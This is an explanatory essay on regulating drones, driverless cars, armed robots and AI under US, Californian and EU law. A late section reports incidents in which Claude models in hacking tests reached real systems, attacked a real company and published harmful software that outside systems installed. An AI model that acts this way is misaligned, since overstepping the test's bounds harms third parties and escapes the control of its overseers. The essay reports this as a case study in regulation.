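Britain widened its drone no-fly zones around airports from one kilometre to about five in March 2019, after the Gatwick closure. Flying a drone in such a zone without permission is an offence, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the drone hit anything or that the pilot wanted to close the airport. But the zone does not physically stop the drone. The drone maker DJI used to program its aircraft not to enter many restricted areas, but in January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

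Remote identification works like a number plate that transmits by radio. An American drone with the standard equipment broadcasts a serial number or session code, its position, height and speed, and the position of its controller. Police near an airport can use the signal to find a careless pilot or to recognise one of their own drones, which would have been useful at Gatwick. But a saboteur can switch the transmitter off, so the absence of a signal does not prove that no drone is flying.

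California's newer rules on driverless cars took effect on 1 May 2026, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote them partly to carry out a 2024 law, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the two-minute and 30-second duties, along with a requirement that companies give emergency workers access to manual controls. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. A company whose cars do not follow an emergency directive may have its permit restricted or suspended, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

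These rules would have only partly helped at the fire near Grant Avenue. The dispatcher would have had a right to an answer within 30 seconds instead of being on hold ten minutes later. The city had sent companies two messages to avoid the area, at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., and a binding directive would probably have kept more cars from driving in. But the duty is to direct the cars to leave, and a car that is already stuck may be unable to move, so somebody would still have to come and move it.

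Until now, companies have had no duty to send anyone to the scene when their cars create an obstruction (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the governor signed another law, SB 1246, that addresses this problem (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It provides for local technicians who can help at the scene, and for fines of up to $10,000 when a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The requirements for local support and remote drivers begin in 2028 (International Business Times UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

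A thirty-minute limit is long for an emergency. The car that delayed the ambulance would probably have exceeded it, but the city's account of the car near Grant Avenue ends only ten minutes after complaints began. One version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, addressed the cause more directly by requiring enough communications capacity for the peak number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions. The senator's summary of the final bill does not mention this requirement.

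These rules still need definitions. The California duties apply to autonomous vehicles but not to a lorry that breaks down with its driver inside, and a smuggler's balloon has no remote identification. However, mistakes about borderline cases matter less than they would in a weapons ban. If one of these rules covers a harmless machine by accident, the owner has to ask permission or answer a telephone, but can keep the machine.

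### Delay compared with weapon harm

The objection that a missed flight or a late bus is nothing like a wound seems right for the airport closures. They cost a great deal of money and ruined many people's plans, but there is no documented death or injury from the closures at Gatwick, Copenhagen or Munich. Even the EU's AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and a four-hour runway closure does not meet that definition.

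Harm is harder to establish when driverless cars obstruct ambulances and fire engines. On 14 August 2023 a San Francisco ambulance crew was treating a pedestrian critically injured in a traffic collision. The patient later died. A fire department report said that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance and that this contributed to the outcome. Cruise replied that one of its cars had left and that its video showed traffic passing the other. Nobody has established that the patient would have lived if the cars had not been there. The city's filing on the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in December 2025 does not give the patient's condition or outcome, so it is evidence of a serious delay but not of an injury.

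Marathons provide better evidence that blocked roads can kill. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017, Anupam Jena and colleagues studied older patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 American cities. On the mornings of marathons, ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer. Of the patients admitted on marathon days, 28.2 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 24.9 per cent of those admitted on other days. Road closures are the most likely explanation, although the study cannot show which patients died because of them.

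Obstruction can plausibly cause deaths, so delay is not always trivial. But a marathon that delays ambulances is not a weapon, and cities deal with the danger by planning routes and keeping crossings open. Such deaths also don't involve the kind of wrong that led states to restrict weapons under the CCW. By contrast, a government that sent drones to close an enemy's airport would commit a hostile act whatever the drones carried, and a use test would cover it without changing the definition of a weapon.

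The worst obstruction by driverless cars may not have happened yet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of cars stopping in the road during an earthquake, flood or fire. San Francisco asked the utilities commission to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that it saw no safety or reliability issue from the power cut that needed to be addressed in those proceedings. The city has the stronger case, because even with a software fix for dark traffic lights, a fire chief would still need to know who will move the cars when the phone network is also down.

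## Civilian systems turned into weapons

Someone who fixes a grenade to a delivery drone intends harm, whereas a falling drone or a stalled taxi can cause it by accident. Criminal law or international humanitarian law already covers the resulting attack. It is harder to say when the drone became a weapon, and a weapons ban gives officials no power over the drone before that point.

| When the machine becomes a weapon | What a regulator can do | How late the rule acts | What it misses |
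|---|---|---|---|
| At design | Ban or license the model | Before anyone owns one | Models designed for ordinary work |
| On sale | Make sellers check buyers and keep records | Before the buyer has it | Buyers who lie, and resales |
| When someone attaches something | Seize the machine and prosecute its owner | After conversion, before an attack | Machines that do damage by ramming |
| When someone changes the software | Forbid the program or the update | Perhaps minutes before an attack | Programs that people copy privately |
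| At use | Stop or punish the user | During or after the attack | Very little, but the first victims are already hurt |

Intervening when a machine is designed or sold would prevent more attacks if officials could tell dangerous machines from harmless ones at that stage. They mostly can't, since almost everyone who buys a quadcopter wants to take photographs. Weapons are attached later, but a police officer can see a gun on a robot, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason for putting one there. New software can turn a machine into a weapon without any visible change, and one update can convert thousands of machines in a day.

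Regulators can also control access to the objects that people attach to civilian systems. Most countries restrict the sale of explosives, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. In peacetime, these restrictions probably prevent more drone bombings than any rule about drones, but they do little in a war, when explosives are widely available.

### Adapted drones in war

Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2016, was the first armed group to use adapted consumer drones on a large scale. That October, a small drone exploded near Mosul while Kurdish fighters were examining it, killing two of them and wounding two French soldiers. The drone fits the CCW's definition of a booby-trap, which includes devices "adapted" to kill. By early 2017, the group was regularly dropping small bombs from commercial quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations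 forces, recalled that about 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped.

Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point later traced the group's equipment purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Most of those purchases would have looked like a hobbyist's order, so a requirement that sellers check their customers would have been hard to apply.

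At the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine in 2022, both armies used consumer quadcopters to find targets and drop grenades. They then turned to small drones that a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. The Ukrainian government said the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a defence institute in London, estimated in early 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems.

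Those figures don't show how many of the drones began as civilian products, and there seems to be no reliable count. Most attack drones now come from workshops that build them for war, often with motors and batteries that hobbyists also buy. A design test covers these drones because their makers are designing weapons, but it doesn't cover the parts, which is the dual-use problem that India raised in Geneva. The test is weakest when a soldier adapts a single civilian quadcopter.

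The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, more than double the casualties of the year before. A better definition of "weapon" would not have protected these people. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity, and its finding did not depend on whether the drones were first sold as consumer products. Pilots controlled the drones and could see their victims on a screen, so these attacks are also poor evidence about autonomous systems.

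On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian airbases, one of them in Siberia, with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country by lorry. The drones were inside wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control, and the Russian drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them.

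By most accounts the drones were Ukrainian-made attack drones, so they were weapons under any of the tests. The lorries were ordinary goods vehicles. They might count as weapons once they were carrying the cabins, since they had become launch platforms, but they still looked like any other lorries. A rule that applied to them when they were designed or sold would have had to cover goods lorries in general.

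IHL forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Lawyers have disagreed over whether this rule applies to an operation that was aimed at parked aircraft and in which Russia reported no casualties. The answer depends on what the attackers did and what they pretended to be, so calling the lorry a weapon would not help answer the question.

### The American ban on armed drones

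In 2015 a student in Connecticut posted a video of a home-made drone firing a handgun, and the local police concluded that technology seemed to have overtaken the law. Three years later, in section 363 of the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018*, the U.S. Congress banned operating a drone that is "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorizes it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

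Congress borrowed the term "dangerous weapon" from a criminal statute on bringing weapons into federal buildings. The statute defines it as any device, instrument, material or substance that is "used for, or is readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury", except a pocket knife with a short blade. The definition covers both how an object is used and what it can readily do, which suits a courthouse entrance, where a guard has to judge whatever a visitor is carrying.

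Section 363 applies this test to the object on the drone, not to the drone itself. This follows from the grammar, because whatever a drone is equipped with must be separate from the drone. Applying the test to the aircraft would also have banned cargo drones from flying without special permission, since an Amazon delivery drone is heavy and fast enough to be "readily capable" of killing someone.

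Under the Act's weapons ban, a grenade is a separate object from the drone carrying it, but elsewhere the same Act counts the grenade as part of the drone's weight. Rupprecht Law's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018* reproduces the definition of a small unmanned aircraft, which sets a limit of 55 pounds including "anything attached to or carried by the aircraft".

The borrowed test covers more attachments than a design test would. A kitchen knife taped to a quadcopter falls within section 363 even though its maker designed it for cutting vegetables. So does a flamethrower that a power company uses to burn rubbish off its cables, unless the FAA has authorized the flight. Read literally, the section would cover every drone, since all are equipped with propellers that can cut an artery and batteries that can start fires, but nobody reads it that way. In its 2019 public warning about the section,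 the FAA gave guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples. People seem to ask whether the object is an addition that the aircraft doesn't need to fly, although the text contains no such condition.

Section 363 does not cover an unarmed drone that a pilot flies into someone's face, because nothing has been added to the drone. Prosecutors would instead use assault law, where American courts have long accepted that a car can be a dangerous weapon if a driver aims it at someone. The section also does not easily cover conversion by software, because a program that steers a surveying drone into people is not a "device" or a "substance" in any ordinary sense.

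The ban also applies only to operating the drone, so a person who builds one with a gun but does not operate it has not broken section 363. The section does not cover robots that walk or roll.

### A Massachusetts bill on armed robots

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would cover both the drone in the garage and the robot that walks.

| | Section 363 | Massachusetts H.5444 |
|---|---|---|
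| Machines | Unmanned aircraft | Robots that move on the ground or in the air |
| Forbidden acts | Operating | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating |
| Test for the attached object | Use or capability | Design |
| Penalty | Civil, up to $25,000 | At least 18 months in custody |
| Main exceptions | FAA authorization | The military, some police uses, waivers from the attorney general |

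The Massachusetts bill defines a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". This could exempt robots with flamethrowers, which were among the machines that worried the bill's supporters. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions such robots among the products already on sale. An Ohio company markets a four-legged one for jobs such as clearing snow and managing wildfires. The company could argue that the flamethrower was designed to burn brush. The bill's examples of weapons include firearms and explosives but not flamethrowers, which a similar bill in the New York State Senate does list.

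Still, the narrower test is easier to defend here than it would be in section 363, because the penalties here are much heavier. A robot that prunes trees with a saw is readily capable of killing someone, so under a capability test, a tree surgeon who owned one could face 18 months in custody.

A separate part of the bill forbids anyone to use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain them. This would cover an unarmed robot that pins a person against a wall if its operator intended this, but not one that simply stops in a doorway.

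In the House debate, Representative Michael Day supported the bill by citing two planned attacks, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). In November 2024 the authorities caught a Tennessee man preparing to attack an electrical substation with a drone bomb. In May 2026 a court sentenced an Arizona teenager who had planned to set off an explosive on a drone at a pride parade in Phoenix. Both cases illustrate the danger, but they are weak evidence for a new law, since the authorities stopped both plans without it. The bill would matter more when prosecutors cannot prove a plot, for instance against someone who sells gun-carrying robots as novelties.

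Police use is more contentious. In 2016, officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives they had put on a bomb-disposal robot. ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, describes this as the only use of deadly force by robot in the country at the time of writing. The Massachusetts bill would let police use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Police could therefore use a robot to blow open a door, but apparently not to kill the person behind it. The bill also makes an exception for testing and training. California's legislature unanimously passed a comparable bill in 2024, but Mintz reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted police too much.

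The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The formal session ended on 31 July without a Senate vote, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* still showed the bill in the Senate Ways and Means Committee at the end of August. Mintz had suggested that the legislature might fold it into a larger economic development bill, but MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) lists no such provision. The legislature can meet informally until 5 January 2027, but a single objection at an informal meeting is enough to stop a bill.

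*Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written at the end of November, claims that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That is overstated, at least for drones, because Section 363 requires the FAA's permission for an armed flight and has no exception for police. According to a California Senate committee analysis, police in that state also need the approval of a local governing body before they acquire weaponized vehicles of any kind. Guariglia presumably wants an outright ban, which neither rule imposes.

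### What six robot makers promised

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, published an open letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. People had been posting videos of commercial robots with guns on them, and some of those robots came from the signatories, according to The Robot Report.

*General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which is still on the website of ANYbotics, one of the signatories, contains two firm promises. The companies will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and they will not support others who do. The other commitments are looser. The companies will review customers' intended uses "when possible" and "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk.

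The pledge doesn't define a weapon or name anyone to check compliance. It covers only general-purpose robots, so a company could build a special-purpose military robot without breaking it. The signatories also say they don't object to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. An army can buy unarmed robots for scouting, and whether its soldiers later attach weapons to them depends on the customer review.

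Boston Dynamics has done the most to support the pledge. It forbids customers to arm its robots, under penalty of losing their licence, and its assistant general counsel testified for an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill in 2025, according to The Robot Report. The company also has a commercial motive. It argues that such a law would stabilise an emerging market, and a ban costs a company less when it applies to competitors too.

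Reviewing customers may achieve little when robots are cheap and anyone can resell them. In 2023 American marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog, and in 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed one carrying a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia. Press reports identified both robots as models made by Unitree, a Chinese company and one of the signatories. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military, and neither case proves that it knew of the buyer's plans.

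Open Robotics could hardly review its customers, because its best-known product, the Robot Operating System, is free software that anyone can download and modify under licences that do not restrict military use. Its promise not to weaponize the software is meaningful for its own work, but it has no practical way to prevent others from weaponizing it.

The pledge was voluntary, and it has had even less effect on competitors. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had already shown a robot dog with a rifle before the letter appeared. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) notes that within weeks of the letter a Chinese company was showing one with a machine gun that a drone could drop into place. Skydio, which supplies many American police drones, did not sign either and has since moved towards allowing weapons in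 some contexts. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes Skydio's chief executive as saying of the company's earlier position that he had "gotten some things wrong".

The signatories wrote that their commitment was not enough and asked lawmakers to act. Their assessment seems fair, because the pledge gives a company grounds to refuse a customer but leaves that customer free to buy from someone else.

### Geofencing

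Manufacturers can also build restrictions into a drone. Geofencing software compares the drone's position with a map and, inside certain areas, warns the pilot or prevents the drone from flying. It works the same way whatever the drone carries, so it can affect both careless pilots and attackers.

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, expanded its flight restrictions after incidents. When an off-duty government employee crashed a DJI quadcopter on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. In early 2017, while Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops with DJI drones, the company also blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul. Nobody has shown that this grounded many of the group's drones. Pilots who did not install the update were unaffected, and other companies were by then openly selling ways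 to remove the restrictions.

Another limitation is that neither geofences nor capability tests can distinguish between two armies using the same drones. In March 2022, Ukraine's government asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones. The company offered to geofence the whole country but warned that this would block every DJI drone there, including those Ukrainian soldiers were flying. DJI suspended its business in both countries the next month, but its drones continued to reach both armies through resellers.

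No-fly blocks built into drones are more promising against careless pilots, who have no reason to defeat them. On 13 January 2025, however, DJI replaced most of its no-fly blocks in the United States with warnings. DJI argued that it had introduced the blocks voluntarily before regulators had tools such as remote identification, that American law did not require them, and that the person flying is responsible. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the change a remarkable shift that could matter a great deal for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

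The evidence since then is suggestive at best. In the first three months of 2025, the FAA received 411 reports of drones flying illegally near airports, about a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. But a wave of supposed drone sightings over New Jersey had made the public unusually alert that winter, and many such reports turn out not to involve drones. The old system had failures too. Four days before the change, a drone that the press identified as a DJI model hit the firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

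Schulman's worry still seems reasonable. A block that stops even some inexperienced pilots near a runway is inexpensive, and DJI's point about responsibility doesn't explain why pilots should be able to dismiss a warning more easily than they could the week before. The change also exposed the weakness of relying on manufacturers. No law required the safeguard that regulators had come to benefit from, so DJI could withdraw it without asking anyone. Lawmakers could make geofencing compulsory around airports and prisons, with a way for authorized pilots to unlock it. That would do little against somebody who has already decided to arm a drone, because they could remove the software limit as part of their preparations.

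## Intended purpose in AI law

DJI could remove its no-fly blocks because no American law required them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does impose duties on companies that make certain AI systems. Apart from bans, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the maker sets out in its own documents.

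The European Commission's *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The evidence for intended purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Because sales materials count, a company that writes a cautious manual but a boastful brochure creates evidence against itself, much as Norinco did with the leaflet for its laser, while a company that is careful in both avoids this problem.

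### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. A program that ranks documents is high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting job applications, but not if the provider sells it for arranging a library. A provider can also exempt a listed system it considers to pose no significant risk, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

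Product law matters more for machines that move. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), a set of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, changes what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

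Suppose a company sells navigation software for warehouse robots and describes it as a way to move boxes faster. Judged by purpose alone, the software is not a safety component. But if a fault could send a 300 kg robot into a worker, the software qualifies however the company describes it. This is an important limit on the provider's control over the classification, and critics who describe the Act as a pure purpose test tend to miss it. The limit is weaker for obstruction. A robot that stalls in front of a fire exit endangers people only if there is a fire, so its provider has more room to argue that the failure is harmless.

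### Misuse, changes of purpose and incidents

The Act has several corrections for cases in which the provider's description turns out to be a poor guide.

The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. If a warehouse robot is high-risk, for example, its provider should expect that workers will sometimes ride on it. This duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. It is foreseeable that someone will attach a grenade to a quadcopter, but this does not affect the quadcopter's classification.

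Another correction, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes with the new provider, and give it access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified, for example in the manual, that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, even if a customer later does so.

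The rule gives repurposing legal consequences, which many definitions of weapons fail to do. It suits a hospital that adapts an office program for diagnosis, because the hospital wants to stay within the law, but a person arming a drone will not apply for a safety assessment. Guidance was also late. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines in June 2026 on high-risk classification and on how responsibility passes between companies.

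The Act uses an effect test for reporting. A serious incident is one in which a system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure

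Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report most incidents, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident includes harm caused "indirectly", so it could cover the death of a patient whose ambulance was blocked by a machine. Most blocked roads and closed runways don't qualify as infrastructure incidents, because the disruption must be "irreversible".

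Only providers of high-risk systems have this duty to report. The effect test therefore applies only to systems that the Act has already selected, mostly by purpose. If any other system kills someone, Article 73 does not require a report.

The July amendments take a more promising approach in their ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company may not market a system intended for this purpose. Unless the system has reasonable safeguards, a company also may not market one whose capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose.

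This combines a purpose test with a capability test, and softens the capability test by taking safeguards into account. A similar rule for drones could let companies keep selling aircraft that can carry and release a load, provided they took reasonable steps to prevent bombing, such as geofencing. The prohibited outcome would be difficult to define, because injuring somebody is a foreseeable outcome of every vehicle, whereas a particular kind of image is fairly easy to define.

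### The dates now in force

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. In July 2026 it postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to when standards became available, but CERRE notes that the legislators chose fixed dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
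|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make the sexual images described above |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I, and matching requirements for machinery |

As of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk duties. Article 73 has formally applied since August, but it has little practical effect because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Companies can also keep selling a high-risk system, including new units of the same model, without meeting these duties if it was lawfully on the market before they took effect and its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design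 changes.

### A warehouse robot and a delivery drone

Suppose a company sells the same navigation program to two customers. One installs it in a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse, and the other in a drone that delivers parcels. In both machines, the program detects obstacles and plans a path around them, and a fault could injure someone.

Until July 2026, the Act's own high-risk duties were due to apply to the robot, if it needed an independent assessment, but not to the drone. Products in Section A of Annex I have to meet the Act's requirements directly, while for products in Section B the requirements apply only through each sector's own rules. Aviation was already in Section B, along with road vehicles, tractors, railways and ships' equipment. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's high-risk duties now apply directly to neither machine. EUROGIP,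 a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the move as excluding the technical obligations for AI in machinery.

| | Warehouse robot | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety law | EU machinery law, with a new regulation applying from January 2027 | EU aviation law and its drone rules |
| How the AI requirements arrive | The Commission must add them to the machinery rules | The Commission must take them into account when it writes the relevant aviation rules |
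| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None in the amendments |
| Serious-incident reporting | Among the duties that the machinery rules must reflect | Not among them, though aviation has its own reporting system |

If the company sold the program to a maker of driverless taxis, EU vehicle-approval rules would apply instead, and the AI requirements would again take effect indirectly.

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* still lists toys and pleasure boats in Section A. A toy robot that needs an independent assessment could therefore face the Act's full duties while a 300 kg warehouse robot does not.

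The robot is still regulated, since machinery law already requires its manufacturer to assess hazards. The drone's operator has to satisfy an aviation authority that knows far more about aircraft than a general AI regulator would. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the amendments, the machinery change is meant to avoid overlapping rules. A sector-by-sector approach seems sensible for collisions, but equivalent rules may come later for the drone than for the robot, because the instruction to take requirements "into account" has no deadline and leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

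### Unarmed military systems

An army's unarmed machines fall outside rules on weapons because they are unarmed, and outside the AI Act because they are military.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the wording of the Act's exclusion. It covers systems that someone markets, puts into service or uses, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. What matters is how people supply and use the system, not what its designers had in mind. The Commission's own summary, European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, instead describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for those purposes. The two versions differ for an army that buys an ordinary logistics program and uses it only to supply its troops. The summary suggests that the Act applies, whereas the legal text, which prevails, suggests that it does not. The same program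 remains covered when a supermarket uses it.

The boundary is harder to draw for security agencies. The Act covers police work but not national security, and according to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A drone that watches a border might serve both purposes on the same flight.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the EU's reasons for excluding military systems, one of which is that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework". This argument is good for a missile but weak for a driverless supply lorry on a public road in peacetime. The law of war does not yet apply to the lorry, and even if it did, the Geneva characterization would require a weapon.

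American policy on autonomous weapons has the same limit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it expressly excludes unarmed platforms, including autonomous ones. One of its aims is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The exclusion fits that aim, because a lorry that runs over a pedestrian has not engaged a target.

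Several other rules still apply to an autonomous supply lorry.

- National traffic law covers it on public roads, often with exemptions for the armed forces.
- EU vehicle approval is available but optional for vehicles that manufacturers build or adapt for the armed services.
- Military safety standards may apply through the purchase contract. The American standard MIL-STD-882E has engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and classify software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware.
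- In wartime, the duty of constant care for civilians binds the commanders who use it.
- If a visiting NATO force's lorry hurts someone in another member state, the alliance's Status of Forces Agreement provides for claims. The host state pays and usually recovers three quarters of the cost from the visiting force's government.

The American safety standard applies a kind of capability test to unarmed machines. Its highest category of software control is for autonomous software that can cause an accident before anyone has a chance to intervene. The NATO agreement works well for driverless vehicles because it covers any "occurrence" for which a force is legally responsible, as well as the acts of its members.

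The lorry is still subject to law despite the double exclusion, but no civilian authority has the power to examine its software before it drives through a town. The main reason is that the army's supplier can skip vehicle approval, which the maker of a civilian driverless lorry must obtain. The AI Act's military exclusion matters less, because road vehicles are in Section B and so even a civilian driverless lorry is largely outside the Act. Making approval compulsory for unarmed military vehicles that use public roads in peacetime would do more to fix this than deleting the exclusion from the AI Act.

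### Rules that start from capability or outcome

The AI Act does not always rely on intended purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks, so the purpose its provider states would be a poor basis for regulating it.

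The Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model presumptively has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. Its provider must notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model does not in fact have such capabilities. Otherwise the provider has to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

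A provider cannot avoid the presumption by selling such a model as a cookery assistant. But the presumption does not apply to the navigation program, which is not a general-purpose model and probably took far less computing power to train.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. The definition does not depend on what the model is for, but it has two other conditions.

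The system must be a frontier model, which means a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways listed in the law: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

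If hundreds of driverless taxis stopped during an earthquake and 60 people died because ambulances could not get through, the deaths would exceed the threshold. But the case would probably fall outside the definition, even if a frontier model were driving the taxis. The taxis would not have evaded anyone's control merely by stopping, and a human driver who panicked and stopped would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. Those crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so the definition depends partly on intention, even though it seems to be about outcomes.

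SB 53 is deliberately narrow, and this has advantages. A law that treated every possible cause of 50 deaths as a catastrophic AI risk would cover businesses such as coach companies. SB 53 is not a general rule on dangerous machines, though readers could mistake it for one because of its casualty figures.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems (Anthropic, 2026). The company had been testing the models' hacking skills in exercises that were meant to be closed. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access.

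One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, treating the company as part of the exercise. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found that this model had disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real. A third stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck.

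The stated purpose was a safety test in a simulation, and it did not predict who would be harmed. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop. They caused harm by pursuing the assigned task recklessly in the wrong place. A delivery drone that hits a crane while delivering a parcel causes harm in the same way.

The purpose was somewhat informative, since anyone who sets a model to break into computers can foresee what might go wrong if it gets out of the test environment. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. A requirement to check the isolation before each test would therefore have been more useful than a better description of the models'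 purpose.

The AI Act would not fit a similar accident in Europe well. It generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing "in real-world conditions". Its definition of real-world testing refers to trials outside a laboratory or simulation "with a view to" gathering data. A company that believed it was running a simulation could argue that the exemption still applied, even though the victims were real. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models might address some of the same risks.

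### Whether liability fills the gap

One objection is that classification matters less than it seems, because anyone injured by a machine can sue. That objection will soon be stronger in Europe, where the EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules will continue to govern older products.

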